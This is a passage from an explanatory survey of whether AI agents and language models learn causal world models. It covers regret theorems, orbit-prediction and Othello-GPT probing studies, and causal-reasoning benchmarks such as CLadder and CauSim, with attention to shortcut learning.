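Limits on causal discovery therefore also limit robustness. Ordinary records of infection and inflammation are consistent with either one causing the other, so no training method can use them alone to guarantee low regret after every intervention.

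### Agents that pursue long goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues studied agents whose repeated actions change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows the current one. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or in the next step. It may also offer a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. An observer can then calculate each transition probability p from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

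√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The transition probabilities form a world model, because they predict how the environment will respond to each action.

The proof again uses a switching point. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. A robot must press one of two buttons and then pull the lever 100 times. Pressing button A succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and pressing button B succeeds if it opens more than k times. B is better at k = 10, and A is better at k = 50. A perfect robot switches at k = 30, the median number of openings, so the switching point reveals the lever's probability.

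An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late. Each pull adds two subgoals (getting to the lever and obtaining the result), and pressing the button adds one more, so a goal with 100 pulls has depth 201. With δ = 0.1, the error is at most 4.8 percentage points. Longer goals can make up for much worse performance. If the robot achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 10,000 pulls, the error is at most 1.4 percentage points.

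The error can be much larger relative to the probability when an event is rare. If the lever opened the door on only 0.1% of pulls, the maximum error for 100 pulls and δ = 0.1 would be 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the probability.

An agent that looks only one step ahead does not need a world model. To have the best chance of opening a door on its next move, a robot only has to know which of two levers works more often. It would make the same choice whether the levers worked 30% and 20% of the time or 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer cannot learn anything about the size of any transition probability from such choices, even if they are perfect. The doctor also made only one decision, but the observer could vary the mixture of interventions until that decision switched. The observer has nothing similar to vary with a one-step agent in a single environment.

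In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered transition probabilities from agents trained on different amounts of data. The average error was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps and queried with goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000 steps and queried with goals of depth 600. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem. However, the agents planned their actions with an explicit model estimated from the data. The experiment shows that an observer can extract such a model from behaviour, but not that agents that start without a model will develop one.

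### New goals and new environments

Adapting to a new environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing a new goal in a familiar one. Suppose an agent on the ward knows, for each treatment it can give today, how likely each combination of infection and inflammation is tomorrow. These probabilities are enough to plan for any goal involving the two conditions, but they fit both a world where infection causes inflammation during the day and one where inflammation makes patients more prone to infection.

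The difference matters if the hospital starts giving every patient an anti-inflammatory drug that was not among the agent's treatments. Infections will become less common if inflammation makes patients prone to infection, but not if infection causes inflammation. To make good decisions after the change, an agent needs a model with the correct causal direction.

A transition model contains some causal knowledge, since it predicts the effects of the agent's own actions. Richens and colleagues suggest that agents may have their own version of Pearl's hierarchy, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge.

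### Average performance and memory

Richens and Everitt excluded tasks in which the decision affects the environment, mainly to simplify their proofs, and expected their result to hold without this restriction. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) later extended the result to such tasks.

Another difficulty is that both theorems depend on the agent's worst performance. If there is just one achievable goal that the agent has no chance of reaching, δ is 1 and the limit on the error disappears. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces worst-case regret with average regret over a set of bets like the one with the lever. It also allows the agent to choose at random, whereas the agents in the 2025 theorem always make the same choice in the same situation.

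The key step is to work out how often an agent with low regret can bet on the wrong side. Suppose one side of a bet succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent that picks the worse side with probability w loses a fraction 0.75w of the best achievable success rate, so a regret of 3% means it picks wrongly 4% of the time. If the sides succeed 51% and 49% of the time, an agent with the same regret could pick wrongly about three-quarters of the time. But such close bets occur only near the switching point, where mistakes have little effect on the estimate.

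One version of Nayebi's result is

average error ≤ 1.73/√n + 1.5 × average regret + a term of order 1/n

where n is now the number of attempts, such as pulls of the lever. Longer goals reduce the first and last terms but not the middle one. An agent with substantial average regret could therefore have a poor model of some transitions, however long its goals are.

Nayebi also considers agents that cannot see the full state of their environment, a case that Richens and colleagues had left open. Different hidden processes can then produce the same observable results on every goal up to a given length, so an observer cannot always recover the true transition probabilities. But to achieve low average regret on prediction tasks, an agent still needs a memory that distinguishes between histories with clearly different futures.

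Suppose two patients look the same today, but one finished a course of antibiotics last week and the other did not. The first has an 80% chance of being well tomorrow and the second 20%. An agent that does not remember the antibiotics must bet the same way on both. Whatever it does, its average regret on the two bets is 37.5%.

Tasks can force an agent to learn only the distinctions they test. In CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level in the original training levels, so they never tested whether an agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

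### How much the theorems prove about real systems

The 2024 theorem's assumptions about competence are very strong. Its interventions include some that nobody would carry out, such as giving a whole ward an infection. Richens and Everitt give the example of doctors, who are expected to make good decisions after moving to a ward where patients have had a different treatment. But doctors who cope with many such changes might still fail after others, and nobody has shown that any real system has low regret under all the interventions the theorem covers.

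Richens and Everitt reply that an agent that is robust to fewer changes should still have learned part of the causal model. This is plausible, but they do not prove how much of the model it would have learned. Their simulation and Nayebi's theorem show that a model can be recovered from an agent that makes mistakes, but they do not address an agent that has never faced most interventions. Richens and Everitt's theorem is also compatible with Nastl and Hardt's finding that non-causal features help in practice, because Nastl and Hardt's datasets contained only a few of the possible shifts.

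The theorems assume a successful agent and do not show how training could produce one. Richens and Everitt argue that rewards earned across many environments create an incentive to learn a causal model. They acknowledge that this incentive is not enough if the training data do not determine the causal structure. Outcome feedback is therefore more likely to produce a causal model when the agent experiences many different interventions than when it learns only from one set of passive records.

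An agent may not store or use a causal model even if an observer can calculate one from its decisions. A program could make the right choices for the mixtures in the painkiller example by storing only the switching points, such as 0.75 and 1/3. The observer could convert these into rates of inflammation, but the program would never do so. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model. They acknowledge that it does not prove that the agent plans with this model, or support deeper claims about what the agent knows. But they argue that the information must come from the agent, because the same extraction method works for every agent and environment that meets their assumptions. Experiments on real networks are needed to find out whether they contain such models.

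The recovered models also leave most counterfactuals open. Nayebi shows that even exact transition probabilities do not generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion, although they do when each action has only one possible result. The hospital's perfect trial had the same problem, since its results fitted two populations in which the drug helped different shares of patients. If an agent's utility depends only on how many patients recover, its best decisions are the same in both populations, so the agent could prescribe perfectly without being able to explain why a particular patient recovered.

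Richens and Everitt say their theorem resolves Pearl's conjecture, but it does so only if human-level AI must have low regret under every local intervention. People do not make near-perfect decisions after every change to their surroundings, so a machine might match them with a causal model that is incomplete or wrong in places. The theorem makes it much harder to argue that a system could be fully robust without any causal knowledge, but it does not determine how much of that knowledge human-level performance requires.

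## What a network trained to predict orbits learns about gravity

The theorems about capable agents do not apply to a system that does well at only one kind of prediction. Planetary orbits make a good test of whether such a system contains a causal model, because there are two well-known ways to predict them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

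F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Extending a planet's ellipse and calculating the force on it give the same forecast for next year, but only the force calculation also predicts the effect of an intervention. For example, if the sun's mass suddenly doubled, a planet on a circular orbit would move into an ellipse, and its closest approach to the sun would be a third of its old distance. Extending the old circle would wrongly predict that the distance stayed the same.

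### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million sequences of planetary positions, leaving out the slight pull of the planets on each other. They trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict the next position in each sequence. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a token.

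The network predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth as large as that of a forecast repeating the planet's last known position.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, or trained it further, to output the force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the force at the other points poorly.

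They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of other solar systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of 1,000 predictions gave five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

None of the formulas resembled Newton's law, and three left out distance. As a control, the researchers gave a simple program the true state of each system and had it predict each force from the two most similar training cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law all five times.

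Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But a single fine-tuned network produced all five sets of predictions, and symbolic regression returns a formula even if no simple one fits. It may be safer to conclude that the network's force predictions follow no simple law.

Training a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses did not help. In a small additional test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of their answers were poor. Their training text included plenty of physics, but the prompt did not tell them that the numbers were forces.

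### The inductive bias probe

A network could fail at this one task even if it has learned something about Newtonian mechanics, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend limited data in some ways rather than others. A network that has learned a certain world model should extend new data in ways that fit that model.

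The probe starts from a proposed world model, which assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. In one experiment, each input is a series of moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1, and the state is the position after the last move. The network has already learned to predict the next move in these series.

The researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and use these labels to make a small dataset D of 100 examples. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on this dataset and record its predictions m̂_D(x) for a separate set of inputs. After doing this with 100 datasets, they compare the predictions for pairs of inputs:

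R-IB = E[1(m̂_D(Xᵢ) = m̂_D(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) = φ(Xⱼ)]

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m̂_D(Xᵢ) = m̂_D(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) ≠ φ(Xⱼ)]

Here 1(…) is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they differ, and E is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures how often the network's predictions match for inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures how often they differ for inputs in different states. The probe does not measure accuracy, because a small dataset may contain no example of a given state, and then either label would be consistent with the world model.

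Suppose there are four datasets, in which the labels for positions 2 and 3 are 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 1 and 1. The table shows how three imaginary networks might classify four inputs after fine-tuning on each dataset. Each digit in a cell is the prediction for one dataset.

| What the network relies on | Right (position 2) | Right, right, left (position 2) | Right, right (position 3) | Stay, right, right (position 3) | R-IB | D-IB |
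|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0011 | 0011 | 0101 | 0101 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Last move | 0011 | 0101 | 0011 | 0011 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Possible next moves | 0011 | 0011 | 0011 | 0011 | 1 | 0 |

The third network treats all four inputs alike because positions 2 and 3 allow the same moves. Its R-IB is perfect, and only its D-IB of 0 shows that it ignores the position. The first network has the best possible score on both measures, since random labels for two states match half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

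The state of a solar system consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously. For orbits, the researchers therefore used random linear functions of the state as labels and measured how close two predictions were:

Î(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −E[(m̂_D(xᵢ) − m̂_D(xⱼ))²]

They compared this with the same quantity for a learner that received the true state. The transformer's predictions were similar for some orbits in very different states and different for some orbits in very similar states.

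### Results for the line and for Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. The networks saw only the sequence of moves, and the state was the resulting board. The rescaled scores were as follows:

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
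|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer that had not learned to predict moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Each trained network's top choice was a legal move every time on the line and at least 99% of the time in Othello. The networks' probe scores were much further from perfect. On the line, the scores were high with only a few positions and fell as the number of positions increased.

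The Othello scores are hard to interpret. An untrained transformer scored at least as well as the trained one, but when the researchers fine-tuned both to report which colour had more discs, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores do better on such tasks, but they report the correlations without their signs. When recalculated from the published scores of all ten trained and untrained networks, the correlations are negative, so networks with better probe scores tended to do worse. The Othello probe also used only different orders of the same ten opening moves, so that networks couldn't succeed just by recognising which moves had occurred.

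The trained networks' mistakes show a clearer pattern. The transformer often treated different Othello boards alike when they allowed the same next moves. Its D-IB was 0.458 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different ones. All five trained networks showed this pattern, both in Othello and on the line. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This makes sense, because the original training signal depended only on the next move.

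### How a short memory changed the result

Ziming Liu and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that a transformer can learn about forces if its designers build in three simple assumptions.

Liu and colleagues' first assumption is that space is smooth. When coordinates are divided into bins, bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours, but an untrained network treats their tokens as no more related than any other two. The researchers therefore used coordinates as ordinary numbers and trained the network to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and true positions.

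The second assumption is that predictions should be stable when the input contains small errors. To forecast a long orbit, a network has to use its own predictions as input, so errors can build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. The researchers added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the true next position as the target:

L = Σ ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖²

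Here f is the network, each ε contains one normally distributed random number per coordinate, and σ sets the amount of noise. With a well-chosen σ, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins for every amount of training data. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when data were plentiful. This may explain why Vafa and colleagues, who had tried both, found that bins worked better.

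With these two changes, the network still did not represent forces precisely while it could use the last 100 positions. A precise representation required the third assumption, that the next position depends only on the recent past. Liu and colleagues built this in by shortening the attention window, the number of past positions the network can use, to two.

Two positions are enough for Newton's method. Without gravity, a planet would move as far in the next interval as it did in the last one. Gravity bends its path towards the sun, so for a short interval Δt,

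r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} + a(r_t) × Δt²

where a is the planet's acceleration, which equals the force divided by its mass. The network already has the two positions, so it mainly has to learn the last term, the effect of the force. It cannot find the ellipse from the shape of the path, because that takes at least three points even if the position of the sun is known.

Given 100 positions of a planet, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it. When the positions are noisy, this works better than estimating the planet's speed from the difference between two positions, because the errors in 100 points partly cancel out. Training to reduce the prediction error therefore favours fitting an ellipse.

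To find out which method each network had learned, the researchers used linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. The R² values of the best estimates were approximately:

| Attention window | Size and components of the force | Dimensions and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

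As the window grew from 2 to 100, the ellipse became steadily easier to read from the activations and the force became harder to read. Networks with longer windows also predicted orbits more accurately.

### Why prediction alone did not select Newton's law

A developer who chose between these networks by prediction error would have picked the one that fitted ellipses. The other network's short window made its forecasts worse but led it to represent the cause of the motion.

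*From Kepler to Newton* argues that such assumptions can be simple and general, without containing much knowledge of the law itself. They are weaker than those in some earlier work. Vafa and colleagues mention a network that recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits after its designers had built in his laws of motion. But Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they knew that Newtonian motion depends only on the current position and velocity. Scientists looking for an unknown law would not know which window to choose or, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, which quantities to look for with linear probes.

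In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that a network that fits ellipses still has a world model, just not Newton's. Liu also counts most people as having a world model because they can predict the flight of a ball without knowing any equations. This is reasonable if a world model only has to predict what will happen next, but a network that only extends ellipses could not predict the effect of doubling the sun's mass. Liu's ellipse-fitting network used continuous coordinates and noisy training, so it does not show that Vafa and colleagues' original network had learned ellipses. Liu and colleagues think the bins prevented the original network from learning a proper map of space.

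More varied training might lead a network to learn Newton's law without a short window. Liu notes that fitting ellipses works for planets but fails for chaotic motion, such as that of three stars of similar mass, while Newton's law covers both. This fits the theorems, in which success at a wide range of tasks leaves fewer possible rival models, but Liu only proposes the idea and reports no experiment. Liu also warns against strictly limiting the window in general, because tasks such as generating video need long-term consistency.

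### Reading and editing an Othello board

Linear probes show that a network's activations contain information about the force, but not that the network uses it. Studies of networks trained on the game Othello have tested whether a network uses the information that probes find by changing the activations.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games of Othello. Its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because another copy trained on games using only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02%.

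Li and colleagues then trained a small neural network as a probe to read the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's activations. At best, the probe was wrong about 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe like this might be computing the board state itself instead of reading it from the activations. A linear probe can do much less computation, and their linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of the squares.

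Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, whereas those linear probes had been trained to classify them as black or white. With the player-based labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of the squares correctly, compared with 75% for black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of the network.

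To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. This intervention on the network corresponds to turning over a disc by hand. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues did as well with a simpler edit, which adds a fixed vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer.

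These edits are good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves, even in situations that could never have occurred in training.

### Why a network may not use what it represents

A network can use information for one task and ignore it in another. Suppose a network's activations encode both the severity of a patient's illness and the patient's ward number, but the network calculates the chance of recovery from severity alone. A linear probe could read the ward number perfectly, but editing that number in the activations would not change the forecast. If the hospital then fine-tuned the network to predict how long patients stay, using only a few examples in which the severe cases happened to be on one ward, it might rely on either feature.

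The same could happen with Othello-GPT. It has to predict legal moves, so its activations contain information about those moves as well as about the board. A few new examples may fit a rule based on the legal moves just as well as one based on the discs. This would explain why Li and colleagues could change a network's predictions by editing its representation of the board, even though Vafa and colleagues found that similar networks often ignored differences between boards in new tasks.

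Othello-GPT may not always need the full board to predict moves either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. The network still seems to use the board, since edits in the second half of the game reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues also cite research that describes Othello-GPT's calculations as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of separate rules of thumb instead of one coherent method.

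A network may therefore be less likely to represent causes when it can predict just as well without them. Early in an Othello game, there is no obvious way to predict the legal moves without keeping track of the discs. However, continuing an ellipse predicts a planet's path at least as well as calculating the force does.

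## What language models learn about causes from text

The network that predicted orbits was trained only on the positions of planets. A language model's training text also contains Newton's law, arguments for it and reports of the experiments that tested it. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to learn that altitude affects temperature. A program could collect measurements from many cities and mountains and infer the causal direction with a method such as LiNGAM, or a language model could learn it from a Wikipedia article that states it.

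Text is still passive data, because a model that only predicts the next token cannot try anything out. But text often reports interventions that other people made. Suppose a medical journal reports that, in a trial that assigned the hospital's drug by coin toss, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 60% without it. A model that learns to predict this sentence has learned the result of an intervention. Zečević and colleagues call this a possible loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, since the observed data now contain causal information. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that reading about an experiment does not make its results observational. However, a model also learns the false claims in its training text.

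A language model might answer a causal question by recalling a fact, such as that aspirin relieves headaches, or by deriving the answer from a causal model given in the question, as in the calculation of the 70% recovery rate from the hospital's graph and records. If the subject is unfamiliar and no causal model is given, it would have to discover the causal structure by choosing experiments and interpreting their results. A language model could be good at one of these and bad at the others.

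### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a program can learn to discover causes without running any experiments during training. Suppose an expert always starts by changing each variable in turn. A program that copies this routine on a new system will gather the information it needs, even if the system works differently from any in its training data. It also has to learn how the expert uses the results to reach a goal.

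In the main experiment, each episode had a new causal system of five variables, A to E. The agent had five steps to set variables to 4 or −4 and see what changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible. The training data came from a hand-written expert that tested every variable and then chose the best action. The agent learned only to predict the expert's actions.

The researchers left out of the training data every system in which D influenced E, even indirectly. They then tested the agent on systems in which D was a major influence on E, and it still earned close to the best possible reward. Simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action produced the highest value of E, can earn some of this reward. But the agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more closely than they matched those of two such rules or two strategies based on correlations.

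The agent needed to run its own experiments at test time. Versions that could only watch the variables, or that skipped this phase, did much worse. The agent also did less well on new systems when its training data included 428 different causal graphs instead of the original 1,277, and it did poorly with 195. In another version, with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent learned to test only those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

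In a harder task, agents saw images of objects and could use a magic wand to change an object's colour, shape or texture. They earned a reward for picking an object that was unique in one of these properties, but had to find out in each episode which property counted. They learned much better when they also had to predict short explanations, for example that an object was correct because it was uniquely square. Explanations could also determine what agents learned when the rewards were ambiguous, as they had been in CoinRun. When the rewarded object in training was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape.

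Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the wand game to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-token prediction. The prompt contained four example games in which, for instance, only colour or shape mattered, and Chinchilla then played a game in which texture mattered. It could solve the new game if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. But the examples always tested colour, shape and texture in the same order, so Chinchilla had few choices to make about what to test. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, the colour and shape games never included a test of texture, and Chinchilla did far worse on the texture game.

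Lampinen and colleagues' results show that a program can learn an experimental routine from passive data and apply it to new systems, but not that it can work out which experiments an unfamiliar problem requires. The training data or prompts always contained an expert's experiments, and the systems were small, with few possible actions. The researchers expect models that also learn from their own actions to develop more robust strategies.

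### The dispute over causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues argued that language models "cannot be causal" and only recite causal facts from their training text. One of their examples is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which probably exists because wealth increases both. In a simplified version, a coin toss decides whether a country is rich. A rich country has high chocolate consumption if a second coin lands heads, and many laureates if a third does. A poor country has neither. The chance of many laureates is 1/2 among countries with high chocolate consumption, but 1/4 if someone makes every country eat a lot of chocolate.

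Data on chocolate and laureates alone would not reveal the second figure. But if a text says that wealth causes both and chocolate has no effect, a reader can conclude that the chance stays at its overall value of 1/4. Zečević and colleagues call a structural causal model whose variables encode such facts about another causal model a "meta SCM". They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the relevant fact was in its training data and giving that fact as the answer minimises the training error. They acknowledge that this would be extremely difficult to prove, since it would require tracing the facts in the training data.

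Zečević and colleagues tested models that are now obsolete. GPT-3 correctly answered 45% of questions about causal chains (such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?") without worked examples, and all of them with examples. They object that a model given worked examples may just be copying the reasoning in them. GPT-4 answered every question correctly without examples, but an earlier version of the paper was already public and may have been in its training data.

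Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about chains of made-up things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". The model could not have read any causal facts about quabs, so it must at least have learned a pattern of reasoning that works with new words. One could still call this parroting, but then the important question is how general such patterns are.

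Other researchers were more optimistic. According to Lampinen and colleagues, Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) studied the information language models hold about real-world causal structure and noted that it could serve as a prior, or starting assumption, for causal analysis. Even recited facts could help. In the hospital's records, for example, the PC algorithm left six possible ways to draw the arrows between severity, drug and recovery. A language model trained on text saying that doctors prescribe according to severity, and that recovery comes after treatment, could pick the right one. This would only work for subjects people have already written about.

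### Deriving causes from correlations

To test reasoning separately from recall, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, created Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 problems. Each describes correlations between variables and asks what follows about their causal relationship. An invented example might be:

"A is correlated with B, and B is correlated with C. A and C are independent. Does A cause B?"

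Suppose A and C are each correlated with B but independent of each other. If there are no loops or hidden common causes, B must be a collider, meaning a common effect of A and C, so A causes B. Suppose instead that A and C are correlated, but independent among cases with the same B. Three graphs are then possible, and A causes B in only one of them. A model that only associates "correlated" with "may cause" would not distinguish these cases.

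The 17 language models that Jin and colleagues tested in 2023 did little better than chance. Fine-tuning improved their scores, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers changed the variable names or reworded the questions, so what the models had learned depended on the wording.

### What a high score on CLadder means

CLadder, another test from 2023, provides the causal graph and the relevant probabilities in each question. A program generates yes-or-no questions about associations, interventions and counterfactuals from structural causal models. *CRAwDAD* (2025) explains that some questions contradict real-world knowledge and others use randomly generated variables, so that a model cannot rely on remembered facts. A question of this kind about the hospital might read:

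"Severity affects who gets the drug and who recovers. The drug affects recovery. Half of the patients are severely ill. Of the severely ill, 40% recover without the drug and 50% with it. Of the mildly ill, 80% recover without it and 90% with it. Does giving everyone the drug increase the chance of recovery?"

The full calculation compares 60% with 70%, so the answer is yes. But comparing only the first two recovery rates, 40% and 50%, gives the same answer. This shortcut would fail if the mildly ill recovered 90% of the time without the drug and 60% with it, because giving everyone the drug would then lower the overall recovery rate from 65% to 55%.

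Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that a shortcut almost always works on CLadder's questions about the average effect of a treatment. It involves comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". They also generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the text. It answered 87% of questions correctly on average, and 100% of those about collider bias.

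Current reasoning models regularly score over 90% on CLadder. Clarke and colleagues think these models most likely learned the shortcuts from copies of CLadder in their training data. New questions from the same generator do not prevent this, because they contain the same patterns. Four open models that had probably not seen CLadder scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 16,000 of its questions, all four scored above 94%, even though the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

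Clarke and colleagues also removed the causal graph and background conditions from the questions, so the questions no longer had a formally determined answer. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because a sensible reader who saw the hospital question without its first two sentences would still guess that severity affects both treatment and recovery, and would do the same calculation.

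Stronger evidence comes from CounterBench, a newer test with similar design and wording. Clarke and colleagues report that models with high scores on CLadder do no better than chance on CounterBench. They have not shown that any particular commercial model trained on CLadder, and they note that other researchers had rated CLadder among the tests least vulnerable to shortcuts. But a score of 90% on CLadder does not establish that a model can do causal reasoning in general.

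Results on other tests vary widely. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025), GPT-5 was at least 99.5% accurate on chains of rules at every depth from 0 to 9, but Claude Opus 4.1 got fewer than half of the shallowest questions right on a version that did not use natural language. *CausalDS* (2026), which tests agents that analyse data, found no consistent leader among recent models; GPT-6, for example, came first in one comparison and fourth in another.

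### Training on causal simulators

If a model can pass a test by learning how its questions are generated, one remedy is to vary the underlying causal systems much more. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) does this for training. Its simulators are structural causal models written as computer programs, with one function per variable. GPT-5 writes most of them, adding one variable at a time. After each addition, an ordinary program checks that the code runs and has the intended structure, and that its causal graph has no loops. GPT-5 is much less reliable when it writes a large simulator all at once, succeeding in only 50 of 100 attempts with 20 variables.

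Most of the training simulators use nonsense names, so no text about the real world can supply the answers. In one of them, a variable called mevu depends on belu, which is either true or false, and on a noise variable, which is either m or n:

| Noise | Mevu if belu is true | Mevu if belu is false |
|---|---|---|
| m | T | F |
| n | Y | N |

Suppose belu is true and mevu is Y, and we want to know what mevu would have been if belu had been false. We can infer from the Y that the noise is n, so mevu would have been N. This is the same method we used for the severely ill patient who recovered.

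When several noise values fit the observations, the checker accepts any outcome that at least one of them would produce. For the patient, both "she would have recovered anyway" and "she would not have" would count as correct, so a model can score well without knowing that the chances are 80% and 20%.

Astorga and colleagues used these problems to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. The model wrote solutions to questions about interventions and counterfactuals, and the researchers ran the simulator to check its final answers. They then fine-tuned the model only on the solutions with correct answers, which is a form of outcome feedback.

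Training worked best when it started with simulators of two variables and moved on to four, six and eight, with the model writing new solutions at each stage. With the same number of questions, this worked better than training on only the smallest or only the largest simulators. Ran-Milo and colleagues had also found that training on only the hardest problems worked poorly.

### How far the gains transfer

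The table shows how often the small model's first answer was correct before and after training on simulators with nonsense names:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New simulators with nonsense names | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| Simulators with medical content | 18.3% | 31.1% |
| Programs based on GSM8K word problems | 33.1% | 39.6% |
| GSM8K problems in words, with some information missing | 13.8% | 19.4% |
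| Asia, a published causal network | 4.0% | 15.5% |
| Cancer, a published causal network | 6.5% | 11.5% |
| Survey, a published causal network | 1.0% | 5.5% |

Scores rose on every test, but most gains were smaller on material that differed from the training data. Qwen3-4B, a newer and slightly larger model without this training, scored 39.6% on the medical simulators, more than the trained model did.

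OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 44.7% on the simulators with nonsense names and 60.9% on the medical ones. These figures are a better guide than CLadder to how recent models handle causal problems that are unlikely to be in their training text. They are low partly because, for questions about interventions and counterfactuals, a model has to predict every variable in the system correctly, and the test systems have up to ten. A model with an independent 92% chance of getting each of ten variables right would get the whole answer right only 43% of the time. Astorga and colleagues did not standardise how much reasoning each model could do, so GPT-5.5 might score higher in other settings.

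Training seems to have made the small model more reliable without greatly extending the range of problems it could solve. On Asia, its first answer was right almost four times as often as before, but the share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts rose only from 22% to 23.5%. That share rose from 30% to 31.5% on Cancer and from 13.5% to 14.5% on Survey. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics and programming.

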